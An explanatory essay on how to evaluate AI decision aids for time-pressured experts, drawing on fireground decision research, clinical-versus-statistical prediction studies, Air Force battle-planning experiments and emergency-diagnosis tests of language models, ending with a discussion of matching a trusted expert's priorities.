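# Judging AI decision aids against how experts decide under time pressure

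## How experienced people decide when time is short

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, warnings or recommendations for a decision that the person makes or may hand over. Examples include a map that forecasts where a fire will spread, a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm, and a program that proposes where to send the next crew. Systems that use artificial intelligence can also draft a whole plan, with reasons.

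Many of the people AI decision aids are meant to help, such as fire officers, nurses and military commanders, work under time pressure, meaning they have too little time to compare their options fully. Suppose a fire commander has one minute to choose between sending a crew into a building and keeping everyone out. An aid could name the option with the best predicted outcome, list several options with their risks, point out a sign of danger the commander has missed, or show nothing. Which of these should it do, and how could anyone tell afterwards whether it was a good aid?

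The answer depends partly on what the commander does in that minute without help. In textbook decision theory, a person lists the options and the criteria, scores every option on each criterion, and chooses the option with the highest total. A computer can do this far faster than a person can. But when researchers began to question experienced commanders in the 1980s, they found hardly any who followed this procedure. Their work belongs to naturalistic decision making, the research tradition that studies how experienced people decide in real settings. *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, collects the tradition's models and methods.

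### The fireground study

The US Army paid for the study that started this line of work, hoping it would provide a basis for future decision aids. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues went to city fire departments, where officers make life-and-death choices far more often than in a peacetime army. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reported interviews with 26 officers who had each served at least 12 years and averaged 23. Each officer described at least one incident that had tested him as a commander. The resulting 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

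They then broke the incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. These were hard to find because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing anything. To establish that an alternative had existed, the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a novice might have foolishly tried, or suggest an alternative themselves. A decision point in this study is therefore a choice that an outsider can see, though the officer may not have experienced it as a choice.

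At 127 of the 156 decision points, or just over 80%, the officer recognised a typical situation and the typical action for it, and took that action. At 18 points, under 12%, the officer compared two or more options side by side. At the remaining 11, no familiar action fitted, so the officer needed a new one. The officers estimated that about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and the researchers judged that 61% came when the fire was about to escape control or someone's life was in danger.

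Klein and colleagues had expected that commanders, lacking time to consider many options, would narrow the field to two and compare those. They had thought this was a radical idea, but commanders compared options even less than they had guessed.

One fire accounts for 8 of the 18 comparisons. In midwinter a huge tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and the oil caught fire. Chiefs from six small towns arrived to find a wall of flame more than fifty feet high, no water on the site and very little foam. None of them had seen anything like it; one recalled that "our heads were like stone". They argued over every move, took the third day off just to plan, and needed a week to contain the fire. They succeeded largely because they called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. Without this fire, the share of decisions in which officers compared options falls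 to about 7%. These commanders mostly compared options when they lacked relevant experience or could see two plausible choices, such as a ladder and the charred remains of a staircase. Even then they usually decided on a single consideration, safety or speed.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. The commander takes in cues such as the colour and amount of smoke, the age and materials of the building, the heat, the wind, and who might be inside, and recognises a type of situation known from experience. From this, the commander has a sense of what can be achieved, which cues to watch, what will happen next, and what action is typical. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place, and gives the order if it works. If problems come up, the commander adapts the action. If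 no adaptation would work, the commander imagines the next most typical action in the same way, and so never has to compare two options side by side.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people settle for a good enough option rather than searching for the best. He did not explain how they could find one without first listing many options. Klein's explanation is that experience orders the options, so the first to come to mind is usually workable. A commander who decides this way also always has an action ready, which matters when a fire is doubling in size.

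The "type" in this account is a blend of many cases. The interviewers expected officers to reason from particular past fires and asked them about it, but found only three clear instances. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, officers' memories of hundreds of house fires had merged into a general sense of how house fires go. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) compares this to using a toaster, which people can do without recalling a particular time they made toast.

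The model has three variants. In a simple match, the commander recognises the situation and acts. When the situation is unclear, or events contradict the first impression, the commander has to diagnose it before an action comes to mind. When the situation is clear but the action is doubtful, the commander tests the action by imagining carrying it out. Klein's first version contained only the simple match and the imagined test; he added diagnosis about ten years later.

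A fire from the original interviews shows how one incident can pass through all three. On a snowy December evening in 1981, a caller reported a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The captain saw no smoke or flame from the front, walked round to the basement, and found the clothes chute burning. The chute was a thin metal duct in a wooden casing that ran to the top floor. An experienced officer knows this type of fire, which climbs a vertical shaft, and the standard response is to get above it and hit it from there. The captain ordered a hose into the building, intending it for the second floor. So far this is a simple match, and he never considered evacuating the residents or attacking the fire from the basement.

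Because of this match, the captain expected a hose on the second floor to be above the fire. Within about three minutes, his crews had reported from the first, second and then third floors that the fire had already passed them. The captain went round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He concluded that the fire had run up the chute, struck the ceiling at the top and spread along the hallway towards the front of the building. This explained why the hoses had failed, and he changed his goal from putting out the fire to getting people out. He called for more crews at once.

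He also needed hoses at the front staircase, which had just become the escape route. His own crews had hoses at the back, but these were already full of water and heavy. He imagined dragging them round and judged that it would take longer than waiting for new crews to arrive with their own. He had tested an action in his imagination and rejected it. This could also fairly be called a comparison of two options for speed, which suggests that testing one option can be hard to distinguish from comparing two. About twenty people got out of the building, but Klein and colleagues said bluntly that the captain's first reading of the situation was wrong because he had not finished looking.

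A rescue from a highway overpass is a purer example of testing options by imagining them. A woman lay semi-conscious, face down, across the metal bars supporting a road sign, while two firefighters held on to her. The lieutenant in charge first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He then imagined fastening it from behind, but thought the strain would hurt her back. A second standard device, a looped strap, had the same weakness, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that he could explain to his crew. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders and which buckles easily from behind, and he ordered it brought out. He did all this in less than a minute, considering the four ideas one at a time.

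The belt failed because it was sized for a firefighter in a thick coat. When the woman began to slide off the bar, she slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realized only afterwards that a rope round her wrists would have held her. This shows a weakness of considering options one at a time. The person stops searching at the first option that passes an imagined test, and that test can miss problems they don't think to imagine. ShadowBox Training likewise describes the test as a fast simulation, not a full weighing of pros and cons.

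### Recovering cues that experts cannot name

If expert decisions rest on recognition, a designer needs to know what experts recognise, and experts often cannot say. One officer in the fireground study had led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on the flames at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room grew very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. He put his order down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire. A designer could build a cue like that into a decision aid, but not a "sixth sense".

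Klein's group developed an interview technique, the critical decision method, to learn how people made decisions during demanding incidents. The interviewer asks the person to describe one such incident from beginning to end and listens without interrupting. They then build a timeline together and go back over it. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what the person saw and heard, what they were trying to do, what else came to mind, and where someone with less experience would have gone wrong. In its firefighting research, the group avoided simply asking "why" because that can lead people to make up a theory about themselves. A session took about two hours, and analyzing each incident took another three to seven.

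Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, reported that the method yields an inventory of critical cues, an account of how the person's understanding of the situation developed, and a classification of the decision strategies. They argued that lists of facts and rules miss what makes someone an expert, because so much of an expert's knowledge is tacit. For example, the rule "leave when the roof is about to collapse" is useful only to someone who can recognize the signs. The fireground interviews captured some of this tacit knowledge. Smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds once water reaches the heart of a fire, and if it stays dark, the crew is probably spraying the wrong place. A roof with fire directly beneath it feels spongy underfoot, but every roof feels spongy to a beginner. Burke and Hendry, in *Decision making on the London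 incident ground*, applied the same method to London Fire Brigade officers and valued it for recording when and why things happened as well as what happened.

The best-known result of the method comes from a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of 22 nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who had on average 13 years of experience. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the nurses could identify infants with potentially life-threatening infections before anyone had run the blood tests. The researchers took the nurses back through particular cases and listed the cues behind these judgments. Some of these cues did not appear in the nursing literature of the time, so the interviews produced medical knowledge that others could check and teach.

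The nurses' accounts could not show how often their judgments were right, because a nurse remembers the infant who turned out to be sick and is less likely to mention the one who worried her for an hour and was fine. Learning how far a cue can be trusted requires counting the false alarms too.

### Novices, forest fires and warships

Klein's group soon asked whether recognition comes with experience. In a 1987 study, Roberta Calderwood, Crandall and Klein compared 12 expert fireground commanders with 12 novices. The novices deliberated more about options and relied less on recognition. Across the study, commanders compared options at fewer than one decision point in eight, close to the original figure, and they deliberated more often about what was going on than about what to do.

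City fires are over quickly, so the next test was in a slower emergency. In *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) studied 17 senior commanders, with a median of 24 years of firefighting experience, during a month of forest fires that involved about four thousand people. Two observers lived in the camps for eight days. They and the commanders identified 110 decision points, and this time the researchers coded how the commander had understood the situation separately from how the commander had chosen what to do.

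In the forest study, commanders relied on recognition both to understand the situation and to choose an action at 51% of decision points, and they compared options at 45%. Recognition was much more common in the city study, partly because it was counted less strictly there. A commander who weighed rival explanations of the situation and then knew at once what to do counted as a case of recognition in the city study but not in the forest study. This difference in coding less easily explains why comparison of options rose from under 12% to 45%. The rise is probably due to time, since a typical decision in the forest took between five minutes and an hour. The researchers had predicted that slower fires and the need to coordinate would lead to more deliberation.

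Commanders also compared options less often on questions within their own job, such as where to cut a fire line (38% of the time), than on organisational questions, such as how a choice would affect another section chief or a local landowner (61%). Taynor and colleagues attributed the gap to expertise, since these men had fought fires for far longer than they had run large organisations. That may be right, but organisational questions also tend to involve more people with a say in the answer, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

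The same person can use both ways of deciding in one afternoon. One man had some eighty people digging a fire line between steep ridges when a scout reported smoke below them, and he sent everyone straight down to the creek. Hours later, with the danger past and his expertise no less than before, he spent several minutes weighing two routes back to camp, one along the water and one over a ridge.

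The commanders in the forest study mostly could not see their fire, whereas a commander at a house fire can feel the heat. At 88% of the decision points, the forest commanders depended on what other people had told them. A decision aid would have been one more source of information, and the commanders would have had to decide how far to believe it, as they did with their scouts.

In 1996 George Kaempf, Klein and two colleagues published a study of US Navy officers in the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. The USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, was an Aegis cruiser. These officers, too, seldom compared courses of action. They put much of their effort into identifying approaching aircraft and working out what the pilots intended.

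### Memories and recordings

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people said afterwards, and memory is an unreliable record of thought. A commander might consider a second option for half a second, drop it, and forget it within a month. People also tidy their stories, and a story in which the expert simply knew what to do is flattering. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people can be unaware of what influenced their own responses.

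Klein and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model, and they had not formally checked whether two people would code the same incident alike. But they had pushed the officers to describe a deliberate choice, and accepted another description only when that failed. They had also asked for the hardest incidents, where deliberation should have been most common. These precautions answer the charge that the interviewers heard what they wanted to hear, but they do not correct for what the officers had forgotten.

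Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders in six UK fire and rescue services and recorded them at 33 real incidents, from house fires to a coach crash with more than sixty casualties. Two researchers, both serving fire officers, coded the footage into three activities: assessing the situation, forming a plan, and carrying one out. Official UK guidance at the time assumed that commanders did these in that order. The two researchers agreed more than 95% of the time on the excerpts they both coded. Within a day, each commander watched the footage and said what they had been thinking, and the researchers used these comments to confirm the coding.

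The commanders mostly skipped planning. In 27 of the 33 incidents, they first moved from assessment straight to action. Incidents averaged 41 instances of assessment and 17 of action, but fewer than 6 of planning. This is good evidence for the fireground study's central claim that experienced commanders usually act without first setting out alternatives, and it does not depend on anyone's memory of an event from months earlier.

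The recordings fit other parts of the model less well. The imagined test consists of anticipating what an action will lead to, and commanders rarely showed any sign of doing this just before they acted. A silent rehearsal lasting a second or two might not show on film, but the commanders could have mentioned it when they watched the footage. For now, the imagined test is the part of the model with the weakest support from direct observation. Experts may use it only when a standard action looks wrong, as it did on the overpass.

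Commanders went straight from assessment to action about as often at low-risk incidents, where they had enough time, as at urgent ones, so time pressure cannot be the whole reason. Commanders with more years in their post did it no more often than the rest, but Cohen-Hatton and colleagues caution that nearly everyone did it most of the time, which leaves little variation for experience to explain. They also suggest that cues at the scene may trigger an action by habit, like other learned associations, with little recognition of the type of situation in between. Someone watching film of a commander giving a quick order could not tell whether it came from an expert understanding of the scene or from habit.

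The researchers also did not assess whether the decisions were good. A quick decision can be wrong, and how much trust such judgments deserve depends on how regular the setting is and how well the person has learned from it. Two of the three researchers, Cohen-Hatton and Honey, evidently saw room for improvement. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, they later tested training meant to make commanders plan explicitly, partly so that they would communicate better with others at the scene.

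### What this leaves open for decision aids

In 1988, Klein and colleagues hypothesized that people under time pressure would ignore aids that offer options, or perform worse with them, but that aids that improve a person's grasp of the situation would help. Their interviews could not test this, because none of the officers had such an aid.

In some of their own cases people needed information about the situation, and in others they needed options. In the first minutes of the clothes chute fire, the captain needed to know that the fire had already reached the fourth floor, and a list of options would not have helped him. But the lieutenant on the overpass understood his situation perfectly well and lacked one option, a rope, while the chiefs at the pumping station lacked nearly all of theirs. A program that proposed the rope would have been useful to the lieutenant even if it had found the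 idea by searching through thousands of combinations, as no firefighter would. Designers therefore have to take into account how experts decide, but that alone doesn't determine what makes a good aid.

There are four ways to judge an AI decision aid. By the results standard, an aid is good if the decisions it makes, or that people make with its help, turn out well, however it works inside. Under priority matching, the aid should weigh competing aims, such as a trapped resident's chances and the crew's safety, as a particular trusted expert would. Under a reasoning match, the aid should reach the expert's choice through the same cues and steps that experts use. An aid can also be judged by how well it supports sensemaking, which means helping people fit what they see to an explanation and revise that explanation when it stops fitting.

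## The case for judging an aid by its results

A resident trapped on the third floor needs the crew to come up the right staircase, and it makes no difference to her whether the captain recognised it or a program calculated it. Supporters of the results standard start from her position. They also argue that long service, confidence and a good explanation are only signs that someone decides well. A count of how the decisions turned out is more direct evidence, so it should outweigh those signs where people can get it. On this view, designers may borrow from the way experts think if that helps, but they have no duty to.

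### Formulas and clinicians

The view owes much to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The judges were predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

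Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Even knowing this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Amos Tversky later founded the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies systematic errors of intuitive judgment.

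*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and four colleagues, covers a much larger set of 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them, the two did about equally well in 65, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8. The clinician therefore did at least about as well as the formula in 73 studies, slightly more than half. Supporters of formulas answer that a tie should go to the formula, which is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. That rule is sensible for an admissions office, but at a fire the commander is already present and somebody would have to type in the cues, so a tie could just as well go to the commander.

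### A formula that copies a judge

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves when both judged new cases. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from the personality test profiles of 861 patients, whose diagnoses other people had settled independently. For each clinician he then fitted a formula, with one weight for each of the test's 11 scales, to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the formulas.

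The formulas that copied Goldberg's clinicians were only slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave the average correlation with the true diagnosis as 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. This last figure is the most useful for judging an aid by its results, because it shows that learning from outcomes helped a good deal more than copying an expert and removing the inconsistency.

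An equation explains how a copy can be better than the original. It comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought of people as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect cues, and Ledyard Tucker gave it this form in 1964:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Suppose researchers give a fire officer the details of several hundred past fires, each described by the same few numbers, such as the building's age and the temperature inside. For each fire, the officer estimates how many minutes passed before the floor gave way. The researchers then fit two formulas, both simple weighted sums of the cues. One predicts the true times. The other predicts the officer's estimates, as Goldberg's formulas did for his clinicians. The terms of the equation are all correlations:

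- r is the correlation between the officer's estimates and the true times, and so measures the officer's accuracy.
- Re is the correlation between the true times and the first formula's predictions. It measures how far a weighted sum of these cues can predict the outcome.
- Rs is the correlation between the officer's estimates and the second formula's predictions. It measures how consistently the officer sticks to one way of weighting the cues.
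- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the officer's weights resemble the weights that work.
- C is the correlation between what the first formula leaves unexplained in the true times and what the second leaves unexplained in the officer's estimates. It is above zero when the officer is picking up something real that the weighted sums lack.

To derive the equation, rescale the true times and the estimates so that each has a variance of 1. Then write each as a prediction plus a remainder:

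true time = Pe + Ue

estimate = Ps + Us

Pe has a variance of Re² and Ue has a variance of 1−Re², while Ps has a variance of Rs² and Us has a variance of 1−Rs². The true time and the estimate each have a variance of 1, so r equals their covariance, which is the sum of the covariances of Pe with Ps, Pe with Us, Ue with Ps, and Ue with Us. The covariances of Pe with Us and Ue with Ps are zero, because the remainders from a least-squares fit are not correlated with any of the cues or with any weighted sum of them. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the covariance of Pe with Ps is G·Re·Rs, the covariance of Ue with Us is C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²), and r is their sum.

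If the formula that copies the officer replaces the officer, the predictions are Ps alone. Their covariance with the true times is G·Re·Rs, and dividing by their standard deviation, Rs, gives a correlation of G·Re. The copy therefore avoids the accuracy lost to the officer's inconsistency, but it also loses everything that C contributed.

Suppose an officer's weights are perfect (G = 1), the officer notices nothing beyond the listed cues (C = 0), and the setting is moderately predictable (Re = 0.6) and the officer moderately consistent (Rs = 0.6). The officer's accuracy is 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the copy's is 0.60. If C is 0.5 instead and nothing else changes, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, since √(1−0.36) is 0.8. The officer's accuracy is then 0.68, higher than the copy's 0.60, because the officer uses valid information that the formula lacks. With these values of G, Re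 and Rs, the two are equally accurate when C is 0.375.

The officer who ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet room shows what C can consist of. Quiet is usually a good sign at a fire, and it became alarming only because the room was also hot and the water was having little effect. A weighted sum that scored heat and noise separately would have missed that combination. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema almost every week. A formula would predict another visit, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

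Supporters of the results standard can accept all of this and ask for measurements of how large C is for real commanders and whether it outweighs their inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein cite a large 2008 review of judgment studies, by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which found that copies generally beat their judges and that the judges' inconsistency is a main reason. Designers can also move a cue out of C and into the formula. For example, once researchers had learned from neonatal nurses which signs of infection they were noticing, anyone could add those signs to a formula, which would raise Re and leave less for the nurse alone to contribute.

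Estimates can correlate perfectly with actual outcomes and still be dangerously wrong. If an officer estimated every collapse time exactly ten minutes too late, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the error might get a crew killed. A test of an aid for firefighters also has to measure the size and direction of errors.

### Battle plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tested software against people who, unlike Goldberg's clinicians, had to decide quickly. For each experiment in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series, software teams spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building or adapting planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat, then tried the tools in a simulated conflict.

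In the first experiment, in April 2025, US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. With the tools, they made decisions about seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the software's errors were on a par with human ones. Because the staff had the tools only on the second run, practice may explain part of the gain.

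In a July 2025 Air Force experiment, people and software each planned which aircraft and weapon to use against each target. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a general on the project quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It added that one change to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both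 accounts can be true, because people also make plans that don't work.

The size of the speed-up depends on which figures one compares. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and got 400-fold, while comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes gives 120-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The eight seconds cover only generating the plans, which somebody still has to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those 300 would be flawed, perhaps in ways that only an expert would spot. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody would need to read all 300, but then the validity of the top few matters far more than the total.

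In the third experiment, in September 2025, the tools had to propose whole courses of action for problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official Air Force account, the software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

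The 97% comes from the best of the tools, while the 48% describes people in general, so the best human crew would have been a fairer comparison. Ohlund himself listed further cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and taken them outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Unlike the software, people forgot parts of it under pressure, but the company behind the winning tool had first reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for the tool.

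These operators were in much the same position as the small-town chiefs at the burning oil tank. The experiment is good evidence that software can plan better than people on unfamiliar problems set out in a written briefing. That is valuable because experienced people run short of options on unfamiliar problems. The experiment does not test an expert facing a familiar kind of problem, such as the captain at an apartment fire.

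Nobody flew any of the plans, so the "results" here are the judgments of Air Force evaluators. The third experiment also didn't settle the problem with clouds, because the simulation could not fully include weather and staff entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

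In May 2026 the Air Force chained together tools for three kinds of decision. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and now completed five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week to practise. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the experiment that followed in July, does not report what share of the plans were workable. In it, Ohlund says that operators will face problems with "no perfect answer". A score like 97% will be hard to define for such problems.

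### Emergency patients

Diagnosis is easier to score than a battle plan, because a patient's disease doesn't depend on who diagnoses it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested an OpenAI model of the o1 generation, first released in 2024, on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians diagnosed the same cases from the same records, and other physicians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. At triage, when patients are first sorted by urgency, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, and the two physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

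The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This lends some support to judging an aid by its results, since triage is also when time is shortest. But the physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they worked from text, without seeing or examining the patients. An emergency doctor at the bedside might have done better.

A newer comparison, from June 2026, involved MIRA, an AI agent that works inside an isolated copy of a hospital's record system. As Nature Asia describes the test, MIRA worked through more than 500 real emergency cases. It questioned a second AI program, which played the patient and gave answers that matched the clinical notes, and it could choose from over 85,000 options when ordering tests and treatment. TU Dresden (2026), where MIRA's developers work, reports that MIRA's diagnoses were more accurate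 than those of the physician comparison groups, and that its treatment decisions were safe and followed guidelines.

Other teams have found much weaker performance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a test from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. The AI agent begins with the triage record, orders tests, and decides when it has seen enough to name a diagnosis. In results published in November, the best agent was right in only about half of the visits, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses. A hospital choosing between an agent and its own doctors would also need to know how many of these diagnoses the doctors miss.

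In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested six models on triage as a conversation between nurse and patient unfolds. They scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large errors lower the score much more than small ones. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the best model scored 0.295. The same models did considerably better when they could read the completed record. The conversations were invented, 425 by a language model and 50 by clinicians, so the results are weaker evidence about real patients. Still, tests that give a model the completed record may overstate how well it would perform at the front desk, where a nurse never has that record.

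Together, these tests support using AI for a second opinion on a written record more strongly than using it to manage an emergency from the first minute. Newer models may well do better, but tests of them would still have to present information in the order it arrives and count dangerous misses separately from average performance.

### When outcomes mislead

Most critics accept that results matter, but they object that in emergency work, outcomes are often a poor guide to how good a decision was. Anyone who judged the overpass rescue by its outcome would call the lieutenant's choice of the ladder belt a success, although the belt failed and the crew below was lucky to catch the woman.

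Luck can also make the worse plan look better. Suppose that residents survive 90% of the time under plan A and 80% of the time under plan B. If crews try each plan once, at two similar fires, the outcomes will be the same 74% of the time, plan A will look better 18% of the time, and plan B will look better 8% of the time. Supporters of the results standard usually reply that it applies to an aid's advice over many incidents, never to a single decision. With about 200 fires under each plan, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. The reply therefore answers the objection for common events, provided that somebody collects the cases.

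Showing that an aid rarely leads to disaster takes many incidents. If the probability of disaster in each incident is p, the chance of seeing none in n incidents is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a fire service would need about 3,000 incidents without a disaster. Services can pool their records, count near misses (such as a crew that left a room a minute before the floor fell), and run simulations. These are good measures, but a simulation can only reveal failures that its designers made possible, so one without clouds will never expose a plan that fails in cloud.

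The hardest problem is that people see only the outcome of the option they took. This mostly didn't affect Meehl's clinicians or the emergency physicians, because they were judging facts that did not depend on their answers, but it does affect an aid that recommends actions. Imagine a department that checks an aid against its last 100 fires and finds that the aid agrees with the commander at 70 of them. Those 70 fires can't show which is better, because the aid and the commander have the same outcomes. Only the other 30 could, and nobody knows what would have happened there on the aid's advice.

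Statisticians can fill part of this gap if commanders have sometimes done what the aid recommends in similar situations. One standard estimate of how well the aid's advice would have worked is

V = (1/n) · Σ mᵢ·yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of incidents, and yᵢ is the outcome of incident i, for instance 1 if everyone survived and 0 if not. mᵢ is 1 if the commander did what the aid recommends and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that commanders take that action in such a situation. If commanders withdraw their crews from one in ten fires of a certain kind, and the aid would always recommend withdrawal, each recorded withdrawal counts as ten fires.

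The estimate depends on two conditions that expert work tends to break. First, commanders must sometimes take the recommended action, but experienced officers mostly take the typical one, leaving few examples of anything else. Second, the record must include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. If captains pull crews out when a roof feels spongy, and nobody writes that down, withdrawing will look worse than it is because the recorded withdrawals come from unusually dangerous fires.

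A randomised trial avoids both conditions. A service could give the aid to a randomly chosen half of its shifts and compare the average outcomes, without knowing what would have happened at a particular fire. This is the best answer supporters of the results standard have, and medicine judges new treatments this way. A trial needs many incidents, and it is acceptable only while nobody has good reason to think one group is worse off. It also measures how crews perform with the aid, which can differ greatly from how the aid performs alone.

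An aid's record, however good, covers only past conditions. Builders change their materials, opponents change their tactics, and developers replace the software itself, so a trial of last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's. Supporters reply that people's experience also goes out of date, and that the remedy in both cases is to keep measuring. This is true, but the chiefs at the oil tank at least knew that their experience did not cover such a fire. A formula will produce a number even for an unfamiliar fire, unless its designers add a check on how far the fire differs from the cases used to build the formula. Someone who knows which cues an aid uses can also predict where it will fail before anyone is hurt. Supporters of the results standard therefore have a practical reason to care how an aid works, because that is evidence about its future results.

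People sometimes disagree about what a good result is. Suppose that over a thousand fires, one aid saves two more residents than another, but ten more firefighters are injured. A perfect trial would establish both numbers but not which aid is better. Fire services already face this problem when they judge their own officers. Kahneman and Klein note that colleagues rate a captain partly by how much damage a fire does before the crew controls it, and say of a good captain that, had he been in charge, the fire "would not have spread as far". Supporters of the results standard can ask a service to decide in advance how much weight to give each outcome, or to report deaths, injuries and damage separately and let others weigh them. Either way, someone has to choose the weights. A service could ask a committee or the public, or it could use those of the commander its crews would most want in charge.

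## The case for matching a trusted expert's priorities

A fire service practises priority matching when it adopts the weights of its most trusted commander. The idea is most attractive where good experts disagree. Suppose a medic can either work on one soldier who will die without help and may die anyway, or treat three others who will probably recover if treated soon. Two experienced medics can agree about every patient's chances and still choose differently, because one cares more about the number of survivors and the other about never leaving the worst wounded, so more data about outcomes would not settle their disagreement.

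The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a programme called In the Moment, which tries to build AI for difficult decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) argues that the usual tests of AI only work if people first agree on the right answers, as they do with traffic rules for self-driving cars. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, defined difficult decisions as those where trusted people disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make the choice harder. He also thought that one fixed set of weights would fail in combat, because what a commander wants changes with the situation.

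Even if no answer is right for everyone, an aid can still decide well on behalf of a particular person. The medic who would otherwise decide, and who has to answer for the decision, has reason to want an aid that would choose as they would. Similarly, people naming a relative to make medical decisions for them in case they fall unconscious look for someone who knows what they care about, even if another relative knows more medicine. Since a medic has no time to explain their priorities during an emergency, somebody has to measure those priorities beforehand.

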